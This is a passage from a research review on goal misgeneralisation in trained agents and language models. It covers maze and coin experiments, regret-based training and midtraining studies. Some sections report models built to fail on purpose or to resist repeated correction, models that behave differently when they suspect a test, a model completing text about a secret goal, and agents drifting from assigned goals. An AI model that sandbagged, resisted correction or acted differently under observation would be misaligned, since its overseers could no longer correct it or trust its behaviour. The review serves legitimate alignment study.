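Most of these games were designed to produce the effect. Shah and colleagues also found it in an agent that other researchers had built to study how one agent can learn by watching another. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, in an order that changed from game to game. It got a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could see its past rewards. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

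During testing, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent could still get around obstacles, but it followed the partner from sphere to sphere, collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which they class as capability misgeneralisation. An agent that gets stuck in this game loses little reward, far less than one that skilfully follows the wrong partner.

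The agent's unintended goal can be described as imitating its partner. Another possible explanation is that the agent wanted rewards and falsely believed that its partner was always right, because it had never met one that was wrong. The penalties make this explanation less plausible. If the agent had been even slightly unsure about its partner, a run of penalties should have changed its mind, since a reliable partner would almost never lead it into one. The explanation works only if the agent was certain about its partner or could not learn from penalties while a partner was present. Either way, no evidence would have changed its belief, which makes that belief hard to tell apart from a goal of following the partner.

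Shah and colleagues' language-model example involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which a computer prompts the user for the values of two unknowns in a sum and then evaluates it. The model then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it generated a question about the value of 6 before giving the answer, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues call the misgeneralised goal "ask at least one question, then answer". Gopher is several generations old, and one could equally describe its behaviour as copying the format of its examples.

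InstructGPT, an early assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting, is a less certain case. Its training may have contained few harmful questions, in which case "be informative" and "be informative when it is harmless" would have earned about the same reward. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the failure would come from the training objective.

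### How to run the test

The same procedure lies behind all of these experiments. For the robot that always took its parcels to a hospital with a red door, it would go like this:

1. List the features that coincided in training. The hospital had a red door, but it may also have been the tallest building, or the one at the end of the longest road.
2. Separate them, changing as little else as possible. The experimenter paints the hospital's door blue and the bakery's door red.
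3. Check that the robot is still competent. If it now drives into walls, the test reveals nothing about its goal.
4. Compare the rival goals. The experimenter counts how often the robot ends up at each building, and how often it would do so if it ignored doors and hospitals altogether. If two goals still predict the same trips, another test has to separate them.

This applies Amin and Singh's idea of moving the walls of a maze to a trained network. The weak point is the list in the first step, which may omit the robot's actual goal. If the bakery happens to be taller than the hospital, an experimenter who never thinks of building height may conclude that the robot is heading for red doors when it is heading for the tallest building.

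### A goal or a habit

The coin agent may have learned to keep moving right and jump over whatever was in the way, without trying to reach anything. An agent with a habit like this gets stuck when something blocks its path, while an agent with a goal looks for another route.

Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This rules out a goal of touching the wall, but it does not distinguish a goal of getting as far right as possible from a habit of moving right. A level in which the agent had to go left first to reach the end would distinguish them.

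| What the agent may have learned | Coin in the middle | End wall it can walk through | Way to the end first leads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Takes the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes left if the coin is that way |
| Touch the end wall | Runs past | Stays at the wall | Goes left, then right |
| Get as far right as possible | Runs past | Goes through | Goes left, then right |
| Keep moving right and jump | Runs past | Goes through | Gets stuck |
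| Result | Generally ran past | Went through every time | Not tested |

The mouse's behaviour in mazes is better evidence of a goal. The path to the upper right corner of a maze often leads down or left, so a mouse with only a habit of moving up and right would end up in dead ends. The mouse got to the corner, so "go to the corner" predicts its movements better than any favourite direction. Followers of Dennett would need no further evidence to say that the mouse has a goal. Representationalists would still want to know whether the network represents the corner as its destination or has just learned which way to turn in each kind of picture.

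Langosco and colleagues conclude that two parts of the coin agent's network learned different stand-ins for the coin. One part, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current scene, and the part that chooses actions learns from these estimates. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and it made no clear difference whether a coin was visible. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent kept walking. These results count against the idea that training gives a network a single goal.

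Their formal definition does not settle the question either. They tested it on paths in a grid of 400 squares. The formula gave paths that led to the target's former location a probability above 0.999 of coming from an agent, and paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route a probability of about 0.07. But the researchers generated these paths by rule rather than taking them from a trained network, so the results show that the formula can distinguish the two kinds of failure, but not how it would classify the coin agent. The formula counts short rules like "keep moving right and jump" as devices, so if that rule best explained the coin agent's paths, the definition would exclude the researchers' best-known example.

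*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a more general test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would behave differently were that outcome guaranteed. For example, a robot that is only trying to get a parcel delivered can stay at home if a courier is guaranteed to deliver it. The original coin agent does not change its behaviour when the coin is guaranteed, so it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places adapt to where the coin is, and they do count as intending to get it. The same test would work for reaching the end of the level, and an agent with only a habit of moving right would fail it for every outcome tested. However, the test works only if the agent can recognise the guarantee. A network that has never seen a level finish itself might keep running because it does not believe that the level will, even if it intends to reach the end.

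### How much the cases show

Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, has expressed the same doubt about habits. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes an interview in which she says that researchers cannot claim these systems learned a goal, and adds, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." She regards "goal misgeneralisation" as shorthand for behaviour that was the same in training and differed afterwards.

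Hadshar also cautions that all the examples she found came from demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and test, and that none had caused harm in the real world. She adds that a wrong goal often looks like a lack of ability. One program for spotting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues suggest that it could be seen as competently detecting rulers, but a hospital would find it bad at detecting cancer and probably not use it. The worrying cases are systems that do well in every check before release, and these are the hardest to find.

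Hadshar was writing in 2023, so her search is weak evidence about current systems. Shah and colleagues themselves raise the most lasting objection, which is that many of their examples were designed to show the effect and so provide little evidence of how likely it is. They would like someone to take the features that stay fixed in a typical training set, vary them one at a time, and count how many of the changes produce a misgeneralised goal.

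The experiments establish that an agent trained with correct rewards can behave competently and still fail to pursue what its designers intended. The habit objection doesn't affect this conclusion, but it weakens the case for predicting that such an agent would find clever new ways to get what it wants.

### Choosing the training environments

The obvious remedy is to separate the features during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and this was enough to make the agent look for coins anywhere.

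*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative situations may have no effect. Suppose the hospital and the red door are in different places on 1% of the delivery robot's training trips. A robot that always goes to the red door still makes 99% of its deliveries. Real training stops short of a perfect score, and if it stops within 1% of the best possible score, it can produce this robot. Friedl and colleagues' ambiguity lemma covers the case where no training trip separates the goals, but the result can be the same when a few trips do.

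They propose to train on whichever situations the agent handles worst compared with what is possible. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a situation $\theta$ is the difference between the best achievable value and the value the policy achieves:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

The red-door robot has no regret on ordinary trips and a large regret on the rare ones that separate the goals. An adversary that picks trips to maximise regret would therefore keep sending it on those trips until it learned to go to the hospital. In *minimax regret* training, the agent tries to make its worst regret as small as possible.

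Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training an agent to minimise its worst-case regret prevents goal misgeneralisation if the training works well enough. An agent that can see which situation it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within $\epsilon$ of that, the agent's regret is at most $\epsilon$ in any single situation, and so at most $\epsilon$ on average over any mixture of situations it meets later. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because it only requires the agent to do well on average over the mixture the designers chose.

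They then tested the idea in three grid worlds: a mouse with cheese usually in a corner, a mouse with cheese usually on a dish, and the keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal unless the intended and wrong goals required different actions in at least about 1% of training levels for the dish, and about 10% for the other two. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower rates. The strongest method makes small random changes to levels with high regret and is given the best possible score for each level. It succeeded in all three worlds at every rate above zero they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

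Designers rarely know the best possible score in a level, so a more realistic version estimates it using the highest score the agent has achieved there. This worked in many cases, but with keys and chests the level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. An agent that has always wasted time on useless keys has never scored well in a level full of them, so its estimated regret there is small. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also finds that current estimates of regret are too poor to identify the hardest levels.

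The guarantee covers only situations that the adversary can create, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. Shah and colleagues' hypothetical scheduling assistant shows how hard it is to create the situations that training needs to include. The assistant learns before the pandemic that Alice meets her friends in restaurants, and it keeps booking tables after she asks for video calls. Few designers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in training. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could also keep track of every goal that fits its training and ask a person when those goals call for different actions, though it might then ask far too often.

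Some researchers have tried to repair agents without giving them the true reward in new situations. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin had moved. It then got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 levels, a 16.2% improvement on the baseline, compared with 3.6% for a standard agent. Just seeing coins away from the ends of levels can evidently help.

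Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 to supervise the cheese-seeking mouse. They paused training two thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 some of the mouse's routes. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that it was unclear whether the mouse was after the cheese or the corner. They then ran the mouse in mazes with randomly placed cheese, had GPT-4 choose the route it preferred in each of 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on its choices. The mouse finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward.

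The agent's behaviour improved for seven of the ten sizes of region in which the cheese had appeared during training. It did not improve when the cheese had always been in the same place. In those mazes, even a perfect reward model would give the same score to an agent that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner, so better feedback could not help until the mazes changed. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the order in which an agent meets different environments also matters.

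### Language models that fail on purpose

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models in which training on one set of questions ruins performance on an identical set. They first taught Gemma 3, a one-billion-parameter model, to respond as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Each question was labeled A or B. Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and Bob did the opposite. After this training, the model was about equally likely to respond as either character.

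The model was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to A questions only. It came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The questions differed only in their label, so the model still had the knowledge it needed to answer B questions. Training on B questions had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

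Refusing to answer is a very simple goal. In another version, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one, such as C when the answer was B. The model has to work out the right answer to do this reliably, so it fails competently. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their models are artificial and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. They built in the characters that training then selected, so the results show that the persona view's mechanism can work, but not how often it does.

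Their mathematical model of the process has an odd consequence for goals that training cannot tell apart. Suppose a system follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, and training adjusts only these probabilities. If two policies earn the same top reward $r$ and the system's average reward is $\bar R$, the odds between them change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2} = (w_1 - w_2)(r - \bar R).$$

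The more probable policy therefore increases its lead until the system reaches its best score. For example, a robot might start with a probability of 0.2 of heading for red doors, 0.1 of heading for the hospital and 0.7 of wandering about for no reward. By the time the probability of wandering has fallen to 0.01, the odds of red doors over the hospital have grown from two to one to about fourteen to one. Training has magnified the early lead of red doors even though the rewards don't favour them over the hospital.

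Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model that resists repeated correction. Each question it was given included a year from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 questions improved its answers for that year, but it still underperformed on questions from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions fixed the problem for 2026 but not for 2027. If developers retrained such a model every year on the latest tasks, its score would recover each time, but the model would fail again when the year changed.

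## Whether training history predicts the learned goal

When two goals earn the same reward, which one a system learns depends on what it learned before and on which features its network picks up most easily. Jason Brown and Edward Young measured both effects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained small networks to find objects in mazes, usually changing the object partway through, and then tried to predict each network's later choices from its training record alone.

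### Agents with one or two past goals

Each maze was a grid of 64 squares, about a fifth of which were walls, and the agent saw it as a picture. In the first experiments, the maze held one object, which was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, a diamond, a plus sign or a ring. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black object. This gave them 12 agents with one training stage and 96 with two.

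Each agent was tested in mazes with two objects. Adding green and two new shapes made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 times with each pair, and each run was scored by which object the agent reached first, or as neither if it reached no object within 200 steps. The agents had never had to choose between objects before, so their choices could easily have been erratic.

To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose $A$ with probability

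$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. The scores can fit an agent only if its choices are consistent. If it prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds, it must prefer crosses to diamonds by a wider margin than in either of those pairs.

Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. On average, 89.7% of these predictions correctly identified the object the agent chose more often, excluding near-ties. The average covers a larger set of 298 agents, many of which had trained in mazes with a second object that earned no reward.

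### What the agents came to value

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red things, while the agent trained on red diamonds had a strong preference for red things and only a slight preference for diamonds. Of all the features the agents trained on, crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. Predicting the goal therefore requires knowing both what earned the reward and which features this kind of network learns easily.

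An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly valued blue things and diamonds after the second stage. That stage contained neither, so the agent was not penalized for continuing to value them. Its latest training alone would have predicted only half of what it pursued.

Existing values also limited the learning of new ones. When an agent trained on red diamonds was then trained on red crosses, it came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. It already headed for red things, so it had little left to learn. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

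### Predicting values from the training record

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. It then imitates training by adjusting the ten numbers to make the agent more likely to go to the rewarded object, until that object's value reaches a target, $1/\tau$.

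Let $\phi$ list the object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the others. The saliency matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature. If the ten numbers start a stage at $w_0$, they end it at

$$w = w_0 + \left(\frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^T \phi \rVert^2}\right) S^T \phi.$$

The top of the fraction is the shortfall, meaning the target minus what the object is already worth to the agent. The rest of the formula divides that shortfall among the object's features. In geometrical terms this is a projection, because it moves the numbers to the nearest point at which the object is worth the target value. For a second stage, one applies the formula again, starting from where the first stage ended. (When the maze also contains an unrewarded object, the update changes that object's features too, and this formula no longer holds exactly.)

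In the simplest case, learning about one feature doesn't affect the others, and each feature makes up a share of the shortfall in proportion to its squared saliency. Suppose shapes have a saliency of 2, colours have a saliency of 1, the target is 5 and every value starts at 0. Shape then makes up four fifths of any shortfall and colour makes up one fifth, so training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. A black cross is then already worth 4, which leaves a shortfall of only 1. Training on black crosses raises "cross" to 4.8 and "black" to 0.2.

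| Training | Cross | Red | Black | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 5.8 |

The method predicts that the agent in the third row would choose a red cross over a black one about 69% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only black ones. No maze in the second stage contained both, so training never corrected the preference.

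### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young fitted the method's settings, including the saliency matrix, to agents trained in one stage, then used the method to predict the choices of agents trained in two. They compared it with a version that ignores the order of the stages, a version that uses only the last stage, and a guess that gives equal probability to reaching each object and to reaching neither. The table shows the average prediction error, where 0 is perfect.

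| Method | Two-stage agents, using settings from one-stage agents | All agents, using settings from all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.185 | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.202 | 0.153 |
| Uses the last stage only | 0.264 | 0.204 |
| Equal odds | 0.378 | 0.368 |

Ignoring the first training stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages hardly affects them. The formula suggests a reason. In its simple version, order has no effect when the two goals share no feature, because each stage then changes a separate set of values. Of the 96 two-stage agents in the first experiments, 48 had goals with no shared feature, and another eight had the same goal twice. Even when the goals share a feature, order may affect only the weaker values. In the worked example, training on red and black crosses at the same time would give "cross" a value of 4.4 and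 each colour about 0.6. Those colour values are wrong for an agent trained in two stages, but "cross" still accounts for most of what the agent does.

In the real agents too, order had strong effects only when the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young conclude that these effects are real but explain a small part of the variation between agents, and that their method may not fully capture them.

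When fitted to all the agents, the method identified the favourite in 88% of the pairs that had a clear one. The figure drops to 79% without the runs in which the agent reached neither object, so part of the success comes from predicting how often agents would reach either object.

### What this means for the stable-goal view and shard theory

The Elo scores give the stable-goal view some support. Training did not require these agents to have consistent preferences between objects, yet a single scale of value accounts for most of each agent's choices. But the goal mixes what training rewarded last with preferences left over from an earlier stage, so a defender of the view would need the whole training record to say what the agent's single goal is.

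Shard theory predicted that mixture. It also fits the red-diamond agent's preference for red things, if the network was representing colour when it was rewarded. The theory lacked a way to measure similarity in cases like the robot's turquoise bay, but Brown and Young's method estimates it from what agents do. In their fitted model, training on diamonds also makes circles more attractive, while training on crosses makes rings less attractive. These estimates require many trained agents and may not apply to a different kind of network.

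The experiment gives less support to shard theory's central claim, that context changes how strongly each value acts. The method gives "cross" the same value in every maze. If the presence of one object greatly changed how much the agent valued another, a single set of scores would have predicted its choices badly. A smaller effect is still possible. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's choices left an error of 0.092, while chance alone would produce only about 0.01 with 100 runs per pair. Some of the agents' behaviour therefore fits no fixed set of scores, but nobody has shown that context explains it.

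These conclusions rest on one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young also trained each agent from a single random seed, so they could not measure how much agents with the same history differ. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this. The preference for shape probably reflects the network's design, since earlier studies found it in other image-processing networks of this type. Adding up features suits objects built from a colour and a shape, but it is much harder to say what the features of a goal like honesty would be.

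### Do earlier stages leave lasting aims in language models?

Language models go through more training stages than the maze agents, and their developers would like to know whether values from one stage survive the next. Much of the seemingly contradictory evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes sense if an earlier value lasts unless later training distinguishes it from competing values.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, can affect a model's behavior even after post-training. They trained one model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text, and another of the same size on the same text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to pick a safe or an unsafe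 action as an AI assistant. The model trained only on ordinary text picked the unsafe action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%.

A third model was trained on documents about AI systems that behaved badly. This raised its rate of unsafe choices to 51%, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on descriptions of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Other ways of adding such documents did cause lasting harm, so the content of an early training stage isn't enough to predict whether it will help or harm. The test also only has the model choose between two written options, which is better evidence of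 what it predicts an AI assistant would do than of what it would pursue over a long task.

Some developers now train models on documents about their intended values between pre-training and fine-tuning, a stage called *midtraining*. Anthropic proposed a version of this because examples of good behaviour may not show which principle explains them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the method in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others read about dispatchers who minimise cost. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest.

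The experiment deliberately creates goal-environment ambiguity, and the earlier training stage largely determined the outcome. The researchers tested GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on cases where the charter and the price favored different crews. The version trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while the version trained on text about saving money chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

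The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the two rules disagreed and the cheapest crew won. After this change, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Replacing the same number with examples that favored the charter reduced how often the money-saving model followed its own rule from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues found this surprising because the midtraining documents contained 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

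This result is less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well, so they don't favour either one. If each of the 164 conflicting examples independently favoured the money-saving motive by odds of 1.1 to 1, together they would favour it by about six million to one. The maze formula gives a related explanation, since a training stage changes values only where the existing ones fall short of what that stage rewards.

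Predicting a goal from a training record therefore requires knowing the record in detail. The two charter-trained models had almost the same history and seemed alike in conversation. Their answers showed about equal knowledge of the charter and the same stated preference for following rules over making a profit.

Midtraining also had less effect on rules that the later examples left out. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with midtraining on documents about the charter and 19% without it. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank further when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with descriptions. Most of these results come from one training run per condition.

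In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern with widely used training data. They followed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training, regularly asking them about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning on example answers quickly set the models' positions. The next stage, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, usually changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs of answers with clearly opposed values, this stage did change the models' positions. Even with the widely used data, however, one method increased the share of supportive answers about climate change by 27 percentage points.

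Training aimed directly at a model's character can also override much of what came before. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained each of three assistants, based on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, to adopt characters such as a sarcastic or a loving one. They repeatedly let a model choose which of two traits to display, had another model judge which it had chosen, and used the results to calculate Elo scores for about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before this training to 0.87 afterwards, even though the models had different histories. Most of the traits concern manner, such as being pedantic or supportive, so deeper aims might be harder to change.

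The subject of later training may affect whether a model keeps an earlier value, even when that training doesn't oppose the value. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had trained on documents expressing compassion for animals and scored 60.2% on a test of that compassion. After training on programming tasks, the score was 65.2%, which was not a statistically significant change, but training on general helpful answers lowered it to 35.7%. The researchers think that general conversation shares more internal representations with compassion than programming does. If so, the result resembles that of the maze agents, which kept values that the second stage of training didn't involve.

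The helpfulness-trained model may have been writing worse answers on ethical subjects of every kind, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the drop. Its score on a test of general moral reasoning in English also fell, from 58.0% to 46.4%. The main comparison used only 30 English questions and one AI judge. But Seawell and colleagues found the same gap between the two kinds of training on questions in other languages, even though all the later training was in English.

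Researchers disagree about whether the effects of midtraining last through reinforcement learning. According to Baines and colleagues, the technical report *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) can last through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues also cite Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that such effects tend to disappear when a model learns to reason.

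In their own trading world, Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task, using a version of Gemma 4. With worked examples, reading about the charter had led the model to follow it 34% more often. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and the model usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, but then picked the cheapest of those left. They could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

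## Whether context changes the goal, the beliefs or the options

Baines and colleagues could have tested whether their model had forgotten the charter's rules by printing the charter in its prompt. A model that had only forgotten the rules would start to follow them, while one that was ignoring them would keep choosing the cheapest crew. But a model might also start to follow the rules because it took the text as an instruction, in which case the prompt would have changed the model's goal as well as its beliefs.

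### Changing one thing at a time

To find out whether a change in behaviour comes from an agent's goal, its beliefs or its options, an experimenter holds two of them fixed and changes the third. With a planner like PlaNet, an engineer could do this by replacing one component. With a language-model agent, experimenters usually have to edit its context instead. They rewrite its instructions to change its assigned goal, supply different facts to change its beliefs, and add or remove tools to change its options.

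Changes to the goal, the beliefs and the options are hard to keep separate, because the model reads about its task, its situation and its tools in the same prompt and can draw conclusions from any of it.

| Edit | Intended change | What else the model might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a trading agent to cut emissions instead of raising profits | Goal | The firm worries about its reputation, so every choice should be cautious |
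| Add a report that a road is blocked | Beliefs | Someone wants deliveries to avoid that road |
| Take away the email tool | Options | The operator does not trust it, or is running a test |

A new instruction may also leave the learned goal unchanged. If the agent's goal was already to do what people ask, the instruction could just be information, like the dispatcher's "not urgent" note.

An experimenter can at least separate an option from the belief that it exists, for example by opening the delivery robot's towpath without telling the robot, or by telling it the path is open while it is still closed. The robot chooses where to head based on what it has been told, but it can get through only if the path is open.

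Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that only work together. In an invented example, an agent cheats on 1% of easy tasks. Making the tasks impossible without adding a way to cheat leaves the rate at 1%, and so does adding a way to cheat while the tasks remain easy. Making both changes raises the rate to 40%. An experimenter who tried each change alone would conclude that neither mattered, but testing all four combinations would reveal an interaction of 40 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 39 percentage points.

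Experimenters also need edits that should make no difference, such as adding a typo, to see how much behaviour varies with wording alone. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the preferences models state with those their choices reveal, includes different framings of a question about medical treatment.

Any of these edits might also make the model think it is being tested. That belief was enough to make Hua and colleagues' model add type hints to its code. Giving an agent a strong motive and a convenient opportunity to misbehave may also make the situation less believable. The agent may then behave well because it has recognized the test, or badly because it is continuing what looks like a story about a bad AI, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to do when it completed a sentence about its secret goal.

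Varying the realism of the setting while keeping the motive and opportunity the same would be better than comparing runs in which the model remarks that the situation seems fake with the rest. That comparison groups runs by the model's own remarks, and the runs in which it becomes suspicious may differ in other ways.

### Preferences that survive rewording

There would be little point in asking which edits change a model's goal if every small edit changed its preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that models' preferences were fairly stable. They asked 23 language models, none released after 2024, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

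They then looked for a single set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Pr(x \text{ chosen}) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the averages relative to how much the two utilities vary, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts it into a probability. If $x$ has an average of 1, $y$ has an average of 0 and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. These utilities fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, which violates transitivity.

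Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They asked the questions in seven languages, added typos, rephrased them and relabelled the options. They also placed the questions after long records of unrelated programming work. The utilities remained strongly correlated across each kind of change.

These checks can miss some effects of context. A correlation stays at 1 if a new context makes every preference twice as strong, so it reflects the order of the preferences more than their strength. The researchers also asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often favoured the option labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Combining the two orders counts this habit as indifference, which is sensible for measuring a preference, but an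 agent that faces the choice only once will act on whichever order it sees.

Changing the character had a much larger effect. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular American politician, its utilities changed to match. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The persona view predicts both results, because a name is very strong evidence about who is speaking, while a typo is no evidence. A defender of the stable-goal view can say that the model's goal was to follow the instruction to imitate someone. On either view, an observer who knows the Assistant's utilities still has to find out which character the model is playing.

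Some apparent effects of wording are really changes to the task. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) offered 12 models a moral dilemma with four answers: the two original ones, a compromise, and a way of reframing the problem. Every model chose the compromise or the reframing more often when the prompt emphasised resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. The first prompt specified what to look for in an answer, so the result is compatible with the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found.

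A model with a constant goal can also act inconsistently because its beliefs are inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate a person's preferences about flights, flats and hotels, for example by judging how much the person would pay. The estimates had large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Because they concerned someone else's preferences, they reveal little about the models' own goals. But a travel assistant that sincerely tried to please its user would book odd trips if it relied on such estimates, and an observer might think its goal kept changing.

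It is also unclear how much a model's expressed preferences affect its work. Mazeika and colleagues found that when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested effort. The researchers measured the preferences of seven models, then attached outcomes that each model ranked high or low to writing and translation tasks. Judges who did not know which outcome was attached found no reliable difference in quality. The study included comparisons to check that better work was possible, that the judges could recognise it, and that the models did not ignore consequences.

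Stalnaker defines a desire as a disposition to act, so if a model's ranking never makes it work harder for what it ranks highly, the ranking is weak evidence of a desire. The ranking could still affect which actions the model chooses, which measuring the quality of its essays doesn't test.

### Goal drift over long tasks

The programming records in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment gave the models no reason to change their preferences. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents such reasons. They put the agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and assigned them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. No stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, news of rivals' successes and emails from unhappy investors pushed the agents towards the other goal, though no message directly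 told them to switch goals.

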